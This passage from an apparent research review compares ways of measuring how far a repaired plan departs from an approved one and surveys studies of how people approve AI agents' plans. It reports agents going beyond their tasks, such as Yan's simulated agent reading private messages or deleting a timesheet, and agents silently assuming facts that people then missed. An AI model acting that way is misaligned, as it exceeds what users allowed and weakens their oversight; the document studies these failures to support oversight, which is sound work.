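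Minimising the distance removes the incentive to add loops, because every extra action increases the distance. But it creates an incentive to keep old actions that have lost their purpose, since dropping one also increases the distance. In the empty transport example, the plan in which the forklift carries the package has five actions if picking up, carrying and delivering count as three. The two empty drives contribute nothing, so the plan's parsimony is 3/5. An executor could calculate this ratio alongside the distance and report any surviving steps that the new plan doesn't need. The executor shouldn't simply delete those steps, because some may be checks that the approver wanted.

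The uniqueness test is less suitable for repairs. Repair A contains every action of the approved plan, so under this test it counts as the same plan with some padding. This is a sensible way to ignore pointless additions in diverse planning, but here it also ignores the contractor's visit, which is not padding. Parsimony doesn't detect the visit either, because Repair A needs all five of its actions and its ratio is therefore 1.

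### Measuring surprise by compression

Goldman and Kuter (2015) argue in *Measuring Plan Diversity* that earlier measures have no theoretical basis and can give inconsistent results on the same plans. They propose defining the difference between two plans by how surprising one is to someone who already has the other. This definition is attractive for approval because an approver who has read one plan mainly wants to know what is new in the next.

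The theory behind it uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given text. If a short program can turn the approved plan into the repair, the repair contains little new information. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so Goldman and Kuter approximate it with ordinary compression software. The result is the normalised compression distance, which Goldman and his colleagues later used to measure the stability of SHOPFixer's repairs:

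NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is texts x and y joined together. Suppose the approved plan compresses to 100 bytes, a repair to 110, and the two together to 130. The distance is (130 − 100)/110, or about 0.27. If the repair were identical to the approved plan, the two together would compress to little more than one alone, and the distance would be close to 0. *Test Set Diameter* (2015) explains that the maximum distance is slightly above 1, by an amount that depends on how well the compression program approximates the theory.

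In *Clustering by Compression*, Cilibrasi and Vitanyi present the method's lack of features and background knowledge as an advantage. The method therefore works on plans of any kind without anyone choosing weights, but users also cannot specify that refrigeration matters. Differences between the vans affect the distance only through the way the plan is written. If the depot called its vehicles "cold-van-1", "cold-van-2" and "dry-van-3", Repair B would share more text with the approved plan than Repair C does, and might score as closer. Plain numbers would not show which vans are refrigerated. *Behaviour Planning* makes a related criticism, that the distance has trouble with differences in naming and in how plans are represented.

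Compression gives a principled answer to how much of the text is new, but neither text mentions the temperature of the box.

### Adding scores or ranking them

If no single measure is enough, an executor could use several, usually by multiplying each score by a weight and adding the results. But many small scores can then outweigh one serious one, particularly when the same event raises several of the scores.

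Suppose van 2 is away, so only Repairs A and C are available. The executor ignores van names, which could be a sensible choice, and adds four equally weighted scores: the normalised action distance, the causal-link distance, the difference in goal timing, and 1 if the box arrives warm.

| Score | Repair A | Repair C |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.20 | 0 |
| Causal links | 0.27 | 0 |
| Timing of the goals | 0.60 | 0 |
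| Box arrives warm | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 1.07 | 1 |

Repair C wins, and the clinic receives warm vaccine. Repair C matches the approved plan exactly on three measures, which just offsets its result on the one that matters. Repair A's whole score comes from a single event, the contractor fixing the van, which adds an action, alters the causal links and delays everything after it by a step. Without the timing measure, the sums would be 0.47 for Repair A and 1 for Repair C, and Repair A would win easily. So adding another measure to be thorough can make the decision worse.

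A larger weight on the cold would correct this case, but someone has to find the right weight, and it may not carry over to the next plan. In a planner that combined distance with estimated effort, Roberts and colleagues found that the best weight depended heavily on the domain and the problem. The two quantities had different scales, so one could dominate whatever the weight. In an earlier experiment, they multiplied one of two costs by factors from 2 to 50, and the planner's solutions became worse as the factor grew, mainly when the two costs conflicted.

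Weighted sums also rule out some reasonable choices. Nguyen and colleagues give an example of seven plans with different times and costs. Five are undominated, which means that no other plan is at least as good on both counts and better on one. Only three of those five can have the lowest weighted sum, whatever the weights. One of the other two takes 10 units of time and costs 12. It is the cheapest plan that finishes within 10 units, so a person with that deadline would choose it.

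Roberts and colleagues instead keep the measures separate. Their planner has a queue of partial plans for each measure and takes from the queues in turn, which seems to have solved some of the problems of scale. An executor could also keep scores separate and discard only repairs that are dominated. Suppose Repair A scores 1 on changed actions and 1 on the first approver's penalty, B scores 6 and 0, and C scores 6 and 1. The executor can discard C without weighting the measures, because A has fewer changes and the same penalty, but the scores alone can't settle the choice between A and B.

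A strict priority order does settle it. The executor compares the repairs by the most important measure and uses the next one only to break a tie. Suppose the first approver puts the cold first, the key second and the number of changed actions last:

| | Box arrives warm | Outsider holds a key | Changed actions | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair B | no | no | 6 | 1 |
| Repair A | no | yes | 1 | 2 |
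| Repair C | yes | no | 6 | 3 |

If van 2 is away, the executor chooses Repair A. The main advantage of a priority order over a sum is that no number of matching actions, links or goal times can make up for a warm box.

But a later measure in the order counts only when the earlier ones tie. If changed actions came first, Repair A would win and the executor would never consider the key. Putting a finely graded measure first has a similar effect, because exact ties are rare. The state-sequence distances of 0.42, 0.48 and 0.55 all differ, so no later measure would affect the choice.

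Even with the right condition, a tiny difference can outweigh everything else if the executor compares exact values. If it ranks repairs first by the probability that the box arrives cold, a repair with a 97.1% chance would beat one with 97%, even if the first repair also gave keys to three contractors. A threshold avoids this. If any chance of at least 95% counts as cold enough, both repairs pass, and the executor goes on to compare who holds a key. In the earlier example with uncertain outcomes, van 2 would pass at 97%, and the hasty fix to van 1 would fail at 80%.

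## What human reviewers respond to

Choosing good weights and priority orders requires knowledge about approvers, but most experiments so far involved no people. The most relevant exception is a study by Kulkarni and colleagues, who asked people to judge robots' plans and then tried to predict those judgements from distances between plans.

### Predicting people's scores from plan distances

Kulkarni and colleagues wanted robots to behave as people expect. Their method uses the robot's own model of a task and a second model of what a person thinks the robot can and should do. A planner finds the optimal plans in the second model to represent the plans a person might expect. The method then takes the expected plan closest to the robot's actual plan and calculates three distances between them, based on actions, causal links and states.

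In the main study, 20 people with driving licences watched simulations of a self-driving car. The researchers had generated 40 plans for 16 driving problems. Four people judged each plan, and each person judged eight plans, except one who judged seven, giving 159 samples. Participants marked each action as explicable if it fitted what they expected and inexplicable if it didn't. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a participant marked as explicable.

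The researchers then trained several statistical models to predict the scores from the three distances. They measured the fit by R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a score someone gave, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction and ȳ is the average score. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1, and always predicting the average gives 0. A second study, on a delivery robot, had only 40 samples, from two people's judgements of each plan.

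| Statistical model | R² for the car | R² for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| AdaBoost | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Single decision tree | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.75 |

Ridge regression multiplies each distance by a fixed weight and adds the results, as an executor using a weighted sum would. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, which sort plans by thresholds such as "state distance above 0.4". The gap between the two models may mean that a distance matters to people only above some level, or only in combination with another distance. In that case, no weighted sum of the three distances would predict people's scores well.

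But the forest may also have partly memorised the data. Kulkarni and colleagues report R² after training and do not mention holding out any data for testing. The car study had only 40 different plans, and a forest can come close to learning each plan's average score from its three distances. A proper test would hold out all the scores for some of the plans. If a random selection of the 159 samples were held out instead, the forest would usually have been trained on other people's scores for the same plans.

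The R² of 0.90 is also surprisingly high because the forest can't account for differences between the four people who judge a plan. The distances are the same for all of them, so it predicts the same score for each. If the R² covers individual scores, their disagreement about the same plan can account for at most 10% of the variation.

Better evidence comes from a later phase, in which a planner used the forest to look for explicable plans on new problems. Ten people scored plans for 13 driving problems, and the explicable plan got a higher average score than the lowest-cost plan on every problem. Nine people judged plans for eight delivery problems, with a similar result. The lowest-cost delivery plans put a drink on the same tray as an electronic device, while the explicable plans used separate trips.

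The learned score did help to choose plans that people found more natural, but it was compared with a planner that ignored people's expectations. A planner that counted how many actions differed from the same expected plans might have done just as well. The paper doesn't report how much each distance contributed to the predictions, so it doesn't establish which of the three an executor should use.

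### When expectations differ from approval

The participants compared a car's behaviour with their own idea of good driving. They had not approved an earlier plan, and nothing had broken down. An approver who knows that van 1 won't start expects some change, and may find a contractor's visit unusual but sensible.

The score also weights all inexplicable actions equally. If an approver objects only to fix(van 1), Repair A scores 4/5, or 0.8. A delivery plan of 20 actions would still score 0.95 if its only inexplicable action left the vaccine in the sun.

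An action distance can miss a difference that matters to people, as a driving example from Kulkarni and colleagues shows. To change lanes, a car has to make three small moves to the left. In the explicable plan, it turns on its left light before moving. In the inexplicable plan, it turns on the light after all three moves. The action distance is 0 because it is calculated from the set of distinct actions in each plan, and these sets are the same. The state distance is above 0 because the light is off throughout the lane change in the inexplicable plan. In a questionnaire, all 20 participants agreed that the car should signal before changing lanes. It was the only one of eight questions on which they were unanimous.

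Respondents split 11 to 9 on two other questions: whether the car should signal as soon as it starts to drift from the centre of its lane, and how strictly it should move over for a parked emergency vehicle. The researchers left both norms out of the model of what people expect. They included norms on which the split was 15 to 5, and followed the majority. The resulting distance measures departure from a plan that the minority didn't expect. If approvers disagree as much about repairs, no single measure can suit them all.

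### What people check before they approve

The text of an approved plan shows what the approver accepted, which may be more than the approver examined.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with a language-model agent on six simulated tasks, including a currency exchange, a credit card payment and a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan for each task and carried it out step by step. The researchers divided participants into four groups, according to whether they could edit the plans and whether they could correct individual actions during execution. Three of the plans had flaws. For each plan, participants said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

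Most people trusted the flawed plans. In the two groups that could not edit them, 79% to 97% did, depending on the task and the group. Being able to edit the plans did not reliably help people tell good ones from bad ones. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans misled people by looking plausible, since they had a clear structure and covered most of the requirements.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing sometimes helped. The currency exchange plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it skipped one of them. In the two groups that could edit this plan, 10% and 13% got a correct result, and nobody did without editing it. But editing also lowered the quality of the three sound plans, from 5 on a five-point scale to averages between 4.3 and 4.8. One participant found planning hard and mostly left the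 plans alone because they looked fine.

The agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already an old model when the study came out, and the flaw in the currency plan involved the tool's own format. The results still matter for minimal repair, because a repair that stays close to an approved plan also keeps the mistakes the approver overlooked. If the executor notices and corrects such a mistake, every distance measure counts the correction as a departure from the approved plan.

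People seem to look more closely at the parts of a plan that involve their own tastes. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf after showing them its plan for approval. In a study with 12 people, seven edited plans, usually to add subjective preferences. When the agent needs a new plan partway through, it asks for approval again. Three participants wanted changes to the plan to be easier to see, but three found it excessive to approve a new plan after asking for the change themselves.

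The participants' views on permission also depended on what was at stake. Half of them thought the agent didn't need permission to put something in a shopping basket, while four specifically wanted it to ask before paying.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the same sessions, with more attention to mistakes. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the child price and estimated it, and only three of the people affected noticed. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

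Both of those people then asked for the resident price. Their instructions hadn't mentioned the assumption, but it mattered to them as soon as they saw it. Other preferences formed only during the task. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average, one the highest price and one only weekend prices. Seven people changed what they were asking for after seeing some or all of the results. A list, made at approval, of the conditions a person relies on may therefore be out of date by the time the plan needs repair.

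In a second study, 12 people judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Part of this gap may come from the tasks, which differed between the displays. Half the participants explained at least one wrong judgement by saying that the process had looked reasonable. An approver may be similarly reassured by Repair C, which has familiar steps in a familiar order.

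Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built the list of requirements and assumptions into a new interface and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in the wrong answer than people with the old interface. So showing assumptions can help, but it doesn't guarantee that people will examine them.

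### How often people say yes

An executor that asks about every doubtful change gets useful answers only if people refuse the changes they don't want. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 11 necessary for the tasks and seven that went beyond them.

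One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a language model let some actions through and passed the rest to the people in it. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The table shows how often people in the first and third groups approved the seven unnecessary actions when asked.

| Unnecessary action | Approved when asked about everything | Approved when asked under their own rules |
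|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add travel insurance for $12 | 35% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass for $25 | 32% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| All seven | 40% | 67% |

Each of these adds one action to the day, so each has an action edit distance of 1. But in the first group, approval ranged from 21% for the public post to 88% for the phone call. This is some of the most direct evidence that people can accept one change far more readily than another with the same edit distance, although the study wasn't about repairs.

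The first group approved 94% of the necessary actions, or about 73% of all requests. They could only allow or refuse an action, so the study doesn't measure how often people would have approved a modified version. The figures also don't measure how often people approve actions in everyday use, when their own money and messages are involved.

The third group's behaviour is a reason not to rely too much on rules that people set in advance. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the unnecessary actions that the agent asked about. Yan cautions that they saw requests only for actions their rules had marked "ask", so the higher approval rate may partly reflect which requests they saw. Some members also joined later without random assignment, but the overall result was similar without them.

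Before the simulated day, all participants said how they wanted the agent to handle eight example actions. In the first two groups, what happened later matched those wishes about 75% of the time. An approver's stated conditions may therefore be a useful guide to a later decision, but they don't reliably predict it.

The session lasted about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effects of months of requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who receive repeated requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. They are also expected to track a long plan, the agent's current state and everything it has already done. An executor that reports every harmless difference adds to this load and may make people less likely to notice the warm vaccine.

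### Inspected, assumed or objectionable

These studies suggest separating three questions about any detail of a plan. Did the approver look at it? Did the approver take it for granted? Would the approver object on learning that it had changed? The answers for one possible approver of the vaccine delivery might be:

| Detail of the approved delivery | Inspected | Assumed | Would object to a change |
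|---|---|---|---|
| Van 1 carries the box | yes | no | no |
| The clinic gets notice | yes | no | yes |
| The box stays cold | no | yes | yes |
| Van 2 stays at the depot | no | yes | no |
| No outsider gets a depot key | no | no | yes |

This approver read "van 1" three times but would be happy with any refrigerated van. The approver also assumed that van 2 would stay where it was, but wouldn't mind if it moved. The approver made no assumption about giving someone a key, because the possibility never came up, but would refuse as soon as the executor mentioned it.

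A record of what appeared on the screen, or even of where the approver looked, is evidence only about the first column. Relying on it would overstate the importance of van 1 and miss both the cold and the key. Approvers may mention the cold if asked what they took for granted. The key is harder to uncover, because nobody had a reason to think about contractors before the breakdown. Often the executor can discover such objections only by describing a particular repair and its consequences.

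An objection can also depend on whether the change is reversible. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found, through interviews and a follow-up survey, that software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. It recommends that limits on an agent stay in force when the agent changes its plan. Of the measures discussed earlier, relative reachability comes closest to measuring reversibility, while action counts and causal links don't account for it.

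The timing of the question matters too. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a procedure in which an agent reviews any material adjustments it made during execution before it reports its results. The review could reveal that a contractor now has a key, and the depot could change its locks. But if the agent had switched to van 3, the vaccine would already be warm. Someone also has to decide what makes an adjustment material, which raises the question of measurement again.

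### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people approve a plan and then compare repairs after it broke. A literature search found no such study, though one may exist. The itinerary experiments by Yuan and colleagues have a similar design, because they begin with trips that a traveller has accepted, but a program scored the repairs. The researchers reasonably treat fewer edits as generally better, but no travellers said whether they agreed.

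An experiment that fills the gap needs participants with preferences of their own. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) tested a planning tool on people recruited online, who had no reason to care about the plans, so it assigned points to each plan property and rewarded participants for finding plans with high totals. This design can show whether a tool helps people find good plans, but not which properties they care about. An experiment could instead ask dispatchers to judge deliveries like the ones they organise, or travellers to judge trips they are about to take.

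The experiment could run as follows:

1. Participants read a plan, edit it if they wish, and approve it. The software records which details they open.
2. Half of them, chosen at random, write down why they approved the plan and what must not change. The others do this only at the end. Comparing the two halves shows whether writing down reasons alters later choices.
3. Something in the plan breaks. Participants see pairs of valid repairs, in random order and without any distances, and choose the one they prefer. They also say, for each repair, whether the executor could have gone ahead without asking.
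4. The software then points out consequences that the text of the plans leaves out, such as the warm box or the contractor's key, and participants choose again.
5. Some pairs appear a second time, to check how consistent each person is.

The question about going ahead without asking is necessary because someone may prefer one repair to another and still reject both. Changes of mind in step 4 would show which things people don't object to until they learn about them.

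The choice of pairs decides whether the experiment can distinguish the measures. The delivery on its own would be a poor test, as the predicted choices show:

| Predicted by | A or B | A or C | B or C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions, with vans named | A | A | tie |
| Causal links, with vans named | A | A | tie |
| States passed through | A | A | B |
| Outcome difference | A | A | B |
| First approver's list | B | tie | B |
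| Second approver's list | A | A | tie |

The four general measures make the same prediction for the first two pairs, so a result in favour of Repair A would not show which one people were following. The experiment therefore also needs plans such as the warehouse example with the other truck and the hanging crate, where the action count and the goal measure favour different changes.

For each measure, the researchers would calculate the share of pairs in which the preferred repair has the smaller distance, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 50%. If a measure has weights, the researchers should fit them on one set of plans and participants and test them on another. They should also test each participant's own list from step 2 the same way, since a list might predict its author's choices better than any general measure.

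About 194 independent judgements would give an 80% chance of distinguishing a measure that is right 60% of the time from guessing, at the usual 5% significance level. Judgements by the same person are not independent. If each person judges eight pairs and those judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 330 judgements from 42 people. That is a modest study, but it would also need a good variety of plans, because judgements about the same plan tend to be alike.

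The results should also be compared with how much people agree with one another. If 70% of approvers prefer Repair B to Repair A, a measure that ranks repairs the same way for everyone can match at most 70% of them. When people split 11 to 9, as they did on two of the driving norms, the limit is 55%.
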